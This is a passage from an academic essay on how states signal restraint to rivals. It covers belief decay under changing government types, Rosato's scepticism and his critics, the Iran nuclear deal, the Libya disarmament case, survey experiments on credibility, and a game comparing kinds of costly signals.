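p₁ = p₀(1 − a) + (1 − p₀)b

The first term covers restrained states that stay restrained, and the second covers aggressive states that reform. Repeating the step n times gives

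pₙ = p* + (p₀ − p*)(1 − a − b)ⁿ, where p* = b/(a + b)

The belief drifts towards p*, the share of time such a state would be restrained over the very long run. The drift is fast when a and b are large. The table starts from a belief of 0.95.

| Chance of turning aggressive (a) | Chance of turning restrained (b) | Long-run belief (p*) | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
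| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

These are forecasts made today, before any new evidence arrives. The receiver's belief about the current government is still 0.95 throughout.

The value of a signal decays at the same rate. In the example from the first section, scrapping offensive weapons raised the receiver's estimate from 40 to 67 per cent. With a and b both at 0.1, that 27-point gain shrinks to about 9 points when the receiver judges the government five periods later.

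The bottom row shows the chance that the state stays restrained in every one of n periods, p₀(1 − a)ⁿ. A cautious rival should probably look at this row even if it thinks that aggressive states sometimes reform, because a single aggressive government can carry out a conquest that a later return to restraint won't undo. Patell and Guest use a version with a single step, in which a restrained state may turn aggressive but an aggressive one never reforms.

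A period is an occasion on which the type could change, and the formula does not specify its length. For a democracy, it might be the four years between elections, so that five periods are twenty years. Mistaking the 10 per cent for an annual rate would put the belief after twenty years at about 0.51 instead of 0.65. A rate of 10 per cent per four-year term is equivalent to only about 2.7 per cent a year. In a dictatorship, a period might end with the ruler's death, and nobody knows when that will be.

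The formula also treats every period alike, whereas real confidence probably falls in steps, around an election or a succession struggle. If power corrupts, a is higher in some periods than in others. Suppose a and b are both 0.02 for four periods, and the belief falls from 0.95 to 0.88. In the fifth period the state becomes dominant, and a rises to 0.3. The belief then drops to 0.62 in one step, despite the four quiet periods before it.

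### Rosato's case that nobody can know

The numbers above assume that the receiver can estimate a and b. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can learn this much about each other. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He summarised the argument in a 2015 International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

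According to Rosato, a rival needs to know how a state plans to use force over the medium to long term. Only a handful of people know these plans. Those people want to keep the plans secret and can lie if pressed, in democracies as much as elsewhere, so the rival has to rely on indirect evidence.

Rosato thinks a state's domestic character is weak indirect evidence of its intentions. Historians with full access to the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony. Even if they settled that question, a state that only wants security might seek it by eliminating its rivals. Shared ideology doesn't guarantee peace either, since by Rosato's count Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War.

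He is also sceptical of behaviour as evidence of intentions. Great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, because cuts would leave them vulnerable. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, they could not agree on which weapons were defensive. International institutions have let powerful members break the rules. Past conduct is informative only if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same conditions at home and abroad. A state planning an attack also has reason to look peaceful, and a peaceful state may act tough to deter attackers.

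Rosato considers a rival's future intentions much harder to know than its present ones. Even if a state somehow learned its rival's current plans, new policymakers could come to power there, or the same ones could change their minds because of shifts in power, new technology or realignments among other states. A state that can't rule these changes out has to build up its forces and alliances, and its rival does the same.

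In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Rosato also denies that several weak clues can add up to a dependable one, and that present intentions are a reliable guide to future ones. The first denial seems too strong. If a receiver starts out 40 per cent confident that a state is restrained and sees three independent clues, each twice as likely to come from a restrained state as from an unrestrained one, its confidence rises to 84 per cent. Rosato's argument is stronger when the clues are not independent, because a state that is hiding its aims will fake all of them for the same reason.

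Rosato tests the theory on five cases that optimists regard as their best. Irfan (2023) lists them in a review, *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*. They include Russia and Germany under Bismarck, Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, and the end of the Cold War. Rosato finds that the two sides in each case stayed acutely uncertain about each other. Irfan finds this persuasive on the whole, but asks how a state can have an intention when intentions exist in a person's mind. The answer affects how often a state's type changes. If intentions belong to individuals, every resignation could be a type shift, while intentions built into laws and institutions would change much more slowly.

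### How his critics answer

Glaser, Kydd, Haas and Owen (2015) criticized Rosato's article in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal. All four had already published reasons for thinking that states can learn more about each other than he allows.

Kydd's reassurance game answers the part of the argument about the present. In the game, a restrained state can cooperate without being certain of its partner. In a single round with the payoffs from the first section, it needed only 50 per cent confidence. Even if certainty is impossible, states may still be able to reach that level.

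Charles Glaser questions whether uncertainty leads to competition. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, place him among the defensive realists, who dispute that fear of a rival's intentions will generally keep even two security-seeking states from cooperating. In Glaser's view, arming is also a gamble. It may protect a state if its rival turns hostile, but it may also make the rival hostile. In the formula, this means the receiver's own behaviour can raise *a*.

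Haas and Owen try to explain a state's intentions by causes that outlast its leaders. Haas argues that leaders judge foreign threats largely by how far the other side's ideology is from their own, and Owen argues that liberal states tend to trust states they regard as liberal. If they are right, *a* should be small as long as the ideology survives. Rosato replies that states with the same ideology have often fought, and that democratic leaders know how to get around the public's preference for peace.

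The disagreement about the future is over how fast confidence decays and how much of it a state needs to cooperate. With a and b both at 0.1, the belief drifts towards 0.5 without ever falling below it, so a state that needs only 50 per cent can go on cooperating indefinitely. If b, the chance that an aggressive state reforms, is only 0.02, the belief falls below 0.5 after about seven periods. A state that thinks its survival is at stake will want far more than 50 per cent, which makes Rosato's pessimism look much more reasonable. He has shown that a is not zero, but to show that competition is inevitable, he would also need to show that a is large or that states can't estimate it even roughly.

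The available experiments do not settle this. Players in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory games responded to each other's signals, but each player kept the same type through both rounds, so they had no reason to fear that the other's type would change.

### Watching what a government does at home

A receiver can also look for signs that a state's type has changed, and domestic policy may show them early. A new government makes dozens of decisions at home before it faces any serious test abroad, and some of these are related to what it wants from other countries. Gorbachev's domestic reforms, for instance, made Western governments trust him more.

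A recent formal model explains why such choices might help even when two states deeply distrust each other. The value of an arms cut depends heavily on whether the rival also cuts, so a restrained state that expects to be cheated won't risk it. But a government's reasons for freeing the press depend mostly on whether it wants a free press.

In one version of the model, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to a restrained state and being cheated is worth −0.9. If 70 per cent of the payoff from a reform depends only on the state's own choice, the reform is worth at least 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.43, even if the rival does its worst. A restrained state therefore goes ahead however little it trusts its rival, and a government with other aims can no longer claim that it held back only out of fear. With these values, this holds when the state's own choice accounts for more than about 45 per cent of the payoff.

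The reforms don't have to be liberal. In 1958 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, cracked down on Egyptian Communists, and American officials who had recently compared him to Hitler began to repair relations with him. A domestic choice is informative when it goes together with a wish to cooperate with the particular state that is watching, but often the two are linked only loosely or not at all. A reform is also evidence about the government that makes it, so it can help a rival quickly update its beliefs after a change of leader, but it is much weaker evidence about the leader after that.

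### Do commitments survive new leaders?

Fearon remarked in 1997 that long-term pledges are not tied to individual leaders the way threats made during a crisis are. A president who makes a public threat and backs down a week later will look weak. The person who breaks a twenty-year-old pledge is probably not the person who made it. Voters may not blame a new leader for dropping a predecessor's promise, and may have chosen that leader partly for saying they would drop it.

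Most commitments nevertheless seem to hold up fairly well. Brett Ashley Leeds and two co-authors reported in 2000 that states had honoured about three quarters of the alliance commitments tested by war between 1816 and 1944. In 2009, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel reported that non-democracies between 1919 and 1989 were more likely to abandon an alliance early after power passed to a leader who relied on different groups in society for support. They found no clear effect of this kind in democracies.

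This result suggests that it is better to count periods by changes in a leader's supporters than by changes of leader. If one general replaces another with the backing of the same party and landowners, the state's type probably hasn't had much chance to change. It has had that chance when a revolution brings in a leader with entirely different supporters. The result also suggests that democracies are not less reliable just because they change leaders more often.

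The evidence on promises of restraint is only indirect. An ally usually has supporters in the other country, such as officers who train with its forces and firms that trade with it, and they will lobby a new government to keep the alliance. A promise to spare a rival may have few such supporters.

Scott Wolford's 2007 paper on what he called the turnover trap presents a theoretical model in which willingness to fight is a trait of leaders, not states, so a new leader takes office without a reputation. Rivals have reason to test that leader, and the leader has reason to stand firm early to discourage later challenges, which makes the start of a leader's tenure dangerous. For reassurance, this means that even a restrained new leader may begin by acting tough, just when rivals are looking for signs of a change.

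### Why turnover can keep a reputation alive

So far, changing types have only made promises weaker. Economists who study reputation have found that they can also have the opposite effect.

In many reputation models, a player behaves well so that others will believe it is a type that always does. If types never change and others observe its conduct imperfectly, this reputation eventually breaks down. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved a version of this result in 2004. After a long enough good record, observers are so convinced that one lapse hardly changes their opinion. The player then has little reason to resist temptation, and as its lapses add up, observers learn its true type.

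Suppose that relations stay calm in 90 per cent of years under a restrained government and in 60 per cent of years under an aggressive one. If types are fixed, a rival that starts out 50 per cent sure that the state is restrained will be 99.97 per cent sure after twenty calm years in a row. One bad year then lowers its confidence to 99.88 per cent.

If the type has a 10 per cent chance of changing each year, in either direction, the rival's confidence never rises above about 83 per cent, however long the calm lasts, because the government might have changed since last year. A single bad year lowers it to about 44 per cent. Each government has to prove itself again, and has a strong reason to behave well.

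Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2001 that this can keep a reputation going in a market where firms sometimes change hands without their customers noticing. Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson extended the idea in 2012. In their model, a long-lived player is occasionally replaced without anyone else seeing it. They found that if replacements are rare and the player is patient, reputation keeps nearly its full value at every stage of the game, not only near the beginning.

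The result applies only partly to states. It requires replacements to be rare and the players to deal with each other often, but a pledge not to attack may face a real test only once. The new government must also have something to gain from the rival's good opinion, and a state that has grown strong enough to ignore its rivals does not. Finally, the good behaviour that turnover encourages may come from an aggressive government that values its reputation. Such behaviour protects the rival but reveals little about the government's aims, so the reputation is then a binding signal, as defined in the first section.

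### The Iran nuclear agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran challenges the idea that democratic promises outlast the leaders who make them. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, well below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the United States promised to hold back a powerful economic weapon. It would stop applying its nuclear-related sanctions, including those that punished foreign companies for doing business with Iran, and would not reimpose them while Iran complied.

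The Obama administration treated the agreement as a political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal with the stroke of a pen.

On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and began to restore the sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the main nuclear limits. The European governments wanted to preserve the deal, but their companies left Iran because they needed access to the American financial system. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits step by step. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

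Iranians read the withdrawal in two ways. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said it confirmed his long-standing warnings against trusting the United States. On that view, America had been hostile all along, so its type had not shifted. Iran's negotiators behaved as if the problem was a change of president. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, the Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that a later president would not withdraw again. American officials answered that no president could give one, and the talks failed.

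Trump returned to office in January 2025 and opened new negotiations that April. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany then used the agreement's "snapback" procedure, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September 2025.

Patell and Guest cite snapback as a precedent for automatic punishment. Once a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep the relief in place. But the procedure could punish only Iran. If the United States broke its commitments, Iran's remedy was to stop keeping its own, and triggering snapback would have restored the sanctions on Iran.

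The change of president explains much of the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal. Hillary Clinton, who lost the 2016 election, had promised to enforce the deal, and Iran's nuclear conduct had changed little between the Obama and Trump presidencies. But Trump did not withdraw immediately. He kept renewing the sanctions relief through 2017, while several senior advisers urged him to stay in. He left soon after replacing his secretary of state and his national security adviser with strong opponents of the agreement.

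New presidents usually leave their predecessors' arms agreements in place. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon signed in 1972, outlasted five changes of president before George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. The Iran deal was different because every Republican in the Senate had opposed it from the start. The chance that the United States would turn against it was therefore roughly the chance that a Republican would win the next presidential election, perhaps one half. Anyone following the news in 2015 could have estimated this, and Iran's leaders may well have done so. They insisted on early sanctions relief and kept many of their centrifuges in storage, where they could retrieve them.

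Washington also lost very little at first by breaking the promise. American sanctions worked without European help, and the agreement contained no penalty for the United States. A president who disliked the deal just as much might have hesitated if leaving had meant losing something valuable.

The 2020 US election brought back many of the officials who had negotiated the agreement, but it did not repair the damage, so turnover does not fully explain it. By then Iran had learned a great deal about centrifuges that it could not unlearn. In August 2021 Iran also got a new president, Ebrahim Raisi, who was far more hostile to the West than the president who had made the deal.

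## Reclassification: when the rival changes its judgement

Reclassification is a change in the rival's judgement of a state's type, whether or not the type has changed. It often follows a type shift, when the rival notices that a new government wants different things. But a state can also lose its rival's trust while its leaders and aims stay the same, either because the rival is correcting an earlier misjudgement or because it is making a new one.

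The sender may do something new that looks hostile. The receiver may reconsider an old signal and decide it meant less than it seemed to at the time. Or new leaders or analysts on the receiver's side may judge the same record differently.

### How a judgement changes

Suppose a rival is 80 per cent confident that a state is restrained, and the state then holds a large military exercise near the border. If 30 per cent of restrained states and 60 per cent of aggressive ones would hold such an exercise, the rival's confidence falls to 67 per cent. The state may have held the exercise only because it was itself nervous.

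In October 1950 American troops in Korea crossed the 38th parallel into the North. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) cites Thomas Christensen's argument that the crossing convinced Mao Zedong of America's aggressive intent, so he dismissed its later promises of restraint. Mao had some grounds for this view, because Washington had by then expanded its aims from defending South Korea to unifying the peninsula. But the Truman administration was not planning to invade China, and Mao's conclusion that war between the two countries was inevitable went further than the change in American aims warranted.

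A rival can also lose confidence without seeing anything new from the sender. Suppose it starts out 50 per cent confident, and the other state withdraws its troops from a disputed valley. The rival thinks that 80 per cent of restrained states and 20 per cent of aggressive ones would do this, so its confidence rises to 80 per cent. Years later it decides that the state was only weak then, and that 70 per cent of aggressive states in that position would have withdrawn too. The same withdrawal now supports a much lower figure:

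(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53

A rival that foresees a state's growing power discounts that state's good behaviour from the start. In this case, the rival treated the withdrawal as fully credible evidence of restraint for years before changing its mind.

A long record of restraint gives less protection if the rival comes to explain all of it in the same way. The last column of the table covers the case of three signals of restraint that the rival treats as independent.

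| Share of aggressive states that the rival thinks would send the signal | Confidence after one signal | Confidence after three signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the rival re-reads a signal, it can lose all the confidence it gained from it, but its confidence will fall below the starting point of 50 per cent only if it decides that aggressive states are more likely than restrained ones to send that signal. A hostile-looking act can also take its confidence below 50 per cent. If the border exercise comes after the rival has re-read the withdrawal, its confidence falls from 53 to 36 per cent.

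The two often go together, and the rival can then easily count the exercise twice, by reinterpreting the withdrawal only because the exercise has made the state look aggressive. It needs a separate reason to think that aggressive states would have withdrawn, such as documents from the time or the example of another state that behaved well while weak and then attacked. A rival that comes to believe that hostile states generally hold back until they are strong will reinterpret everything the state did before it became strong.

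The state can do little about this, since it can't go back and make the same gesture from a stronger position. It can show restraint now that it is strong, which would be better evidence, but the rival may already be less willing to wait and see.

A change in who does the judging can have a similar effect. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced his troop withdrawals at the United Nations. Reagan had already said in public that he no longer thought of the Soviet Union as an evil empire. Six weeks after the speech, Reagan's vice-president, George H. W. Bush, took office and ordered a review of policy towards Moscow that lasted into the spring. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested on television that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. Nothing important had changed in Moscow in those six weeks. Bush came round, but Gorbachev had to persuade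 the American government a second time.

New leaders may read the evidence as their predecessors did and still reach a different conclusion. In the valley example, a leader who started out 20 per cent confident instead of 50, and who accepted the original reading of the withdrawal, would end up 50 per cent confident instead of 80.

In a more recent example from Yoder and Haynes, the first Trump administration expressed high confidence that China was hostile while experts still disagreed about Chinese intentions. But China had been growing more assertive for several years, so the change of administration probably explains only part of the change in American judgement.

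### The same signal, different receivers

Experiments can hold the sender constant and vary what receivers know, or compare how different receivers react to the same signal. Historical cases rarely allow such clean comparisons.

In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory games, each player saw the partner's first move, guessed the partner's type and said how sure they were. A correct guess earned 50 cents. Restrained players defected on the first move in 43.4 per cent of the cases where cooperating was the better choice, given how others were actually playing. With trust at two thirds and middling opening stakes, defecting was worth $0.65 on average, compared with $0.91 for cooperating.

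The defectors also learned less from their partners. After seeing the partner cooperate, their trust rose by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 points for players who had cooperated themselves. Defectors guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time and cooperators 79 per cent. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition that some people have and others don't. The comparison between defectors and cooperators is weaker evidence than the randomised parts of the experiment, because players chose whether to defect. Someone who has just defected may also be reluctant to believe that the partner was friendly.

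Even among restrained pairs who began with trust at two thirds, cooperation in the second round never rose above 54 per cent. Kydd's model predicts that all of them would cooperate.

People also resist reassurance from countries they already distrust. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals changed the minds of those who needed reassurance least more than anyone else's, which drove opinions further apart.

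If everyone had read the signals in the same way, opinions should usually have moved closer together. Take a sceptic who is 20 per cent confident that Iran is restrained and an optimist who is 80 per cent confident. A signal that both consider four times as likely to come from a restrained state would raise them to 50 and 94 per cent, shrinking the gap from 60 points to 44. If the sceptic, who most needs persuading, gives the signal no weight, the gap grows to 74. Kertzer and his co-authors attribute this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence that suits one's existing views and dismiss evidence that doesn't. But an unbiased sceptic could also give the signal no weight, believing that an aggressive Iran would have signed the agreement too.

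### Why bad news counts for more

People also give more weight to threatening acts than to conciliatory ones. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Participants took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but they did not regard the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. Kim explains this by negativity bias, a general tendency for bad information to affect people more than good.

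This makes trust much easier to lose than to regain. Suppose a mobilisation is three times as likely to come from an aggressive state as from a restrained one, while a withdrawal is only 1.2 times as likely to come from a restrained state as from an aggressive one. One mobilisation would lower a rival's confidence that the state is restrained from 80 to 57 per cent, and it would take about six withdrawals to restore it.

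Some of this caution may be sensible. An aggressive state gains a lot by looking peaceful, and withdrawn troops can return. But restrained states also mobilise, usually out of fear, and a receiver that treats every mobilisation as hostile will misjudge them.

### Power, past conduct and broken promises

Cebul and his co-authors tested directly whether a state's power makes its assurances less credible. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 American adults to play policy advisers in a scenario set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China says it looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses.

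The researchers randomly varied whether participants read that the United States or China had military superiority in the region. They also randomly varied whether participants read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States gave in (a measure of whether they believed the assurance) and if it refused (whether they believed the threat). They also chose among four responses ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it whatever the consequences.

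| What participants read about China | Belief in its assurance | Belief in its threat | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has military superiority | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| It kept its agreement with Vietnam | +0.34 | About 0 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less so. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat, and it made participants about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Power had a small effect on how believable assurances were. It shifted answers by less than a twentieth of the scale and alone explained under 1 per cent of their variation.

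A rising state has a large stake in whether a record of restraint cancels out the distrust that power creates. Cebul and colleagues found no sign that the effect of power depends on a state's record, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out that a record of restraint makes the effect much larger or smaller.

In their scenario, the China that broke its agreement had also behaved more aggressively, so participants might have been reacting to either. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the two. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Takei told half of them that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments.

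When participants learned of the earlier commitment, China's rating fell by 0.40 points and the share who thought they would probably believe it fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share who thought they would probably believe it fell by five points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). Although the build-up was the same in each case, participants judged a country more harshly once they knew it had promised otherwise, and judged the rival more harshly than the ally.

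These results are less robust than they first appear. Takei also asked about support for the change in policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the country's government and citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons on these measures were significant, and China did not suffer more than Japan on any of them. The experiment measured what a state loses after breaking a promise, but Takei leaves open whether the prospect of that loss makes the promise more believable when the state first gives it, which is what a sender would want to know.

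### From citizens to governments

The people in all these surveys were American citizens, as were the participants in Quek's experiment on costs. Such samples can reveal habits of judgement that officials may share. They also show what kind of public pressure a government might face. Public opinion seems to have encouraged the Eisenhower administration to respond to Soviet overtures in the 1950s, and Israel to respond to Egypt's in the late 1970s.

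The effects may differ in size among officials. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that political elites are more patient than the public, better at thinking several moves ahead and less inclined to gamble when they face losses. They argue that officials would therefore think harder than ordinary citizens about what happens after a concession. That is a reasonable argument about the direction of the effect, but officials also have intelligence reports, colleagues and careers to consider, and no survey of the public can show how these change the result.

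Governments also judge their rivals collectively. In a large experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed them less in response to new information. If groups judge hostility in the same way, a cabinet could be harder to reassure than its members would be separately. The surveys also can't show how officials in Beijing or Tehran judge American promises, and better sampling of Americans wouldn't change that.

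### What leaders and their analysts pay attention to

Archives give more direct evidence about governments. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former officials to find out which evidence shaped governments' judgements of an adversary's long-term intentions. She studied British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

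Yarhi-Milo found that her cases fit what she calls selective attention better than they fit signalling theory, which implies that governments attend mainly to costly behaviour, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, or to changes in military strength. Leaders tend to notice evidence that suits their own theories and expectations, and give a lot of weight to vivid impressions, especially those from meeting the other side's leaders in person. Intelligence organisations concentrate on weapons and forces, because that is what they collect information about and know best.

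Leaders who already distrust an adversary can dismiss a reassuring act as deception, or say it was done for economic or domestic reasons and so revealed nothing about the adversary's foreign policy. American sceptics could attribute Gorbachev's arms cuts to the state of the Soviet economy, which badly needed relief from military spending.

A state that wants to be believed may therefore need different signals for different people. Analysts can count destroyed missiles, but destroying them may not impress a president who judges by character. A series of friendly summits may persuade that president but not the next. Personal impressions can also be badly wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain privately judged him a man who would keep his word. Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not ask whether the observers she studied were right, so her findings explain how governments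 form their judgements but not which methods produce accurate ones.

### Does past conduct matter at all?

Re-reading the past matters only if rivals pay attention to it. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis mostly don't, and that they judge a threat's credibility by whether the adversary has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. From 1958 the Soviet Union repeatedly set deadlines for the West to leave Berlin and let them pass. Press found that Western leaders still took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear power grew. If reputation mattered most, they should have taken each new threat less seriously.

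Press was writing about threats. If his argument also holds for assurances, past restraint never earned a state much trust, and a rival has little to reinterpret. The rival would judge the state's promise by what the state could gain by attacking now, so a power shift would directly make the promise less credible.

Later research has gone mostly against him. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, reviewed several new books and saw in them an important step towards consensus that reputation matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reported in 2015 that countries that had backed down were more likely to face later challenges. They suggest that past conduct may have much of its effect before a crisis starts, by influencing who issues a challenge, in which case documents from the crisis would understate its importance.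 On assurances in particular, a 2016 statistical study by Todd Sechser found that states were more likely to resist demands from a challenger that had been aggressive towards them before, and from one better able to project power. This finding, like the experiment about the Diaoyu Islands, is consistent with both past conduct and present strength mattering.

Rivals may remember the past but draw a different lesson from it than the sender intended. According to War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, Saddam Hussein concluded from several episodes, including the American decision not to advance on Baghdad in 1991, that the United States would not accept heavy casualties to remove him. American leaders could have pointed to that decision as evidence of limited aims, but Saddam saw it as a sign of weakness and a reason to resist them.

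### Libya and the lesson North Korea drew

On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had suspected that the two governments meant to disarm him and then attack anyway. As Cebul and colleagues recount, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his removal.

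*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the closing chapter of a book on coercion, describes how London and Washington overcame his suspicion. They shut out people who might have wrecked the deal, and they privately showed the Libyans what British and American penetration of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had already revealed. A state that fears its confession will become a pretext for attack risks less by confessing what the other side already knows. Libya handed over its nuclear equipment, and in 2006 the United States restored full diplomatic relations.

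In February 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and his forces moved to crush them. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and two days later American, British and French forces began attacking. By mid-April the three countries' leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Qaddafi in power. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck his convoy as it fled Sirte, and rebel fighters caught and killed him.

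Within days of the first strikes, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that the 2003 bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it, made attractive by promises of security and better relations. In January 2016, after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, its state news agency cited Qaddafi and Saddam as rulers who had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes. When the American national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament in 2018, North Korean officials objected angrily and threatened to abandon a planned summit with President Trump.

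Those statements are on the record, but we can only infer whether they explain North Korea's conduct. A government determined to keep its weapons would have had reason to cite Libya whatever it privately believed. North Korea had already tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so the events of 2011 can't have created its distrust of American assurances, though they may have strengthened it.

The claim that the 2003 assurance was a trick is also an inference, and probably wrong. Governments that planned to disarm Qaddafi and then attack him would hardly have restored relations and waited more than seven years. Nobody in 2003 foresaw the uprising, and both the American president and the British prime minister had changed since then. The promise may well have been sincere when Bush and Blair made it, but that would do little to reassure another ruler deciding whether to disarm, since Qaddafi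 lost his protection either way.

No one knows whether keeping the nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi. In 2003 it was still far from producing a bomb, and many of its centrifuge parts were in crates. Libya might have built a weapon with another seven years of work, or its enemies might have attacked sooner to prevent it.

Iran's leaders drew much the same lesson in public. In March 2011 Khamenei mocked Qaddafi for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. Four years later his government accepted limits on its own nuclear programme. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* treats this as evidence that other forms of assurance can overcome a reputation for breaking promises. But Iran gave up much less than Libya had, and it could resume the work if the United States broke its word.

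## Which kinds of cost survive which shift

A government usually has to choose how to reassure a rival before it knows whether its power, its aims or its successors will change. Patell and Guest compare the four kinds of cost in a small game, set out in the appendices to their paper. They build it from Fearon's signalling models and Powell's model of shifting power, but their sender wants to show restraint instead of resolve.

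### The game

State A is about to gain a decisive advantage over State B. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and it chooses a signal of size m. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would end the game. If B holds off, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. B knows everything except A's type, and initially believes that A is restrained with probability π.

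If the two sides stay at peace and A doesn't use its advantage, both get zero. In a preventive war, each side loses c. If A exploits its advantage, B loses V_B, which is larger than c, so B would rather fight early than be exploited later. An aggressive A gains V_D from exploitation, and a restrained A gains nothing. Suppose c is 10, V_D is 50 and V_B is 100.

The kind of cost determines in which outcomes A bears m. The table gives the payoffs for an aggressive A. A restrained A has the same payoffs, but with zero in place of V_D.

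| Outcome | Tied hands | Reducible | Sunk | Installment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −c | −c − m | −c − m | −c |
| A exploits its advantage | V_D − m | V_D − m | V_D − m | V_D − m |
| A holds back | 0 | 0 | −m | −m |

Without a signal, B weighs a certain loss of 10 from war against a 1 − π chance of losing 100. It attacks unless it is at least 90 per cent sure that A is restrained, so a signal can prevent a war only if B's trust starts below that level.

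### Tied hands and reducible costs

Suppose A stakes a bond of 60 on its promise. Once it has its advantage, an aggressive A would get 50 − 60 = −10 from exploiting it and 0 from holding back, so it holds back. B can foresee this and has no reason to attack. Without the bond, B would attack and either type of A would lose 10, so both types post the bond and keep their word. This is a pooling equilibrium. Patell and Guest prove that it exists, for both tied hands and reducible costs, exactly when m is at least V_D.

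Suppose a power shift raises the gain from exploitation to 200 while the bond stays at 60. An aggressive A would then net 140 by breaking its word. If B expects the shift, the bond is useless from the start, and A would have to stake at least 200.

In the game, a state that keeps its word never forfeits its bond, so a larger bond costs it nothing extra. Models of threats have the same feature. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev points out that nothing in the standard model limits the penalty leaders can arrange for themselves, and that it is demanding to assume they can make it high enough. Real bonds can also be forfeited by mistake. If A has a probability f of forfeiting a bond of size m because of a false alarm, the bond costs it f × m on average, and A prefers this to a war only if f × m is less than c. A bond of 60 is worth posting if the risk of a false alarm is below about 17 per cent,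 and a bond of 200 if the risk is below 5 per cent.

B may also be unsure how much A could gain. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance of a gain of 50 and a 20 per cent chance of a gain of 200. The bond of 60 then fails only if the gain is 200 and A is aggressive, so B's expected loss from waiting is (1 − π) × 0.2 × 100. B waits if it is at least 50 per cent sure that A is restrained, compared with 90 per cent without the bond. A bond too small for the worst case can still prevent a war, which supports Patell and Guest's view that restraint is much easier to demonstrate when rivals are uncertain about what an advantage would bring.

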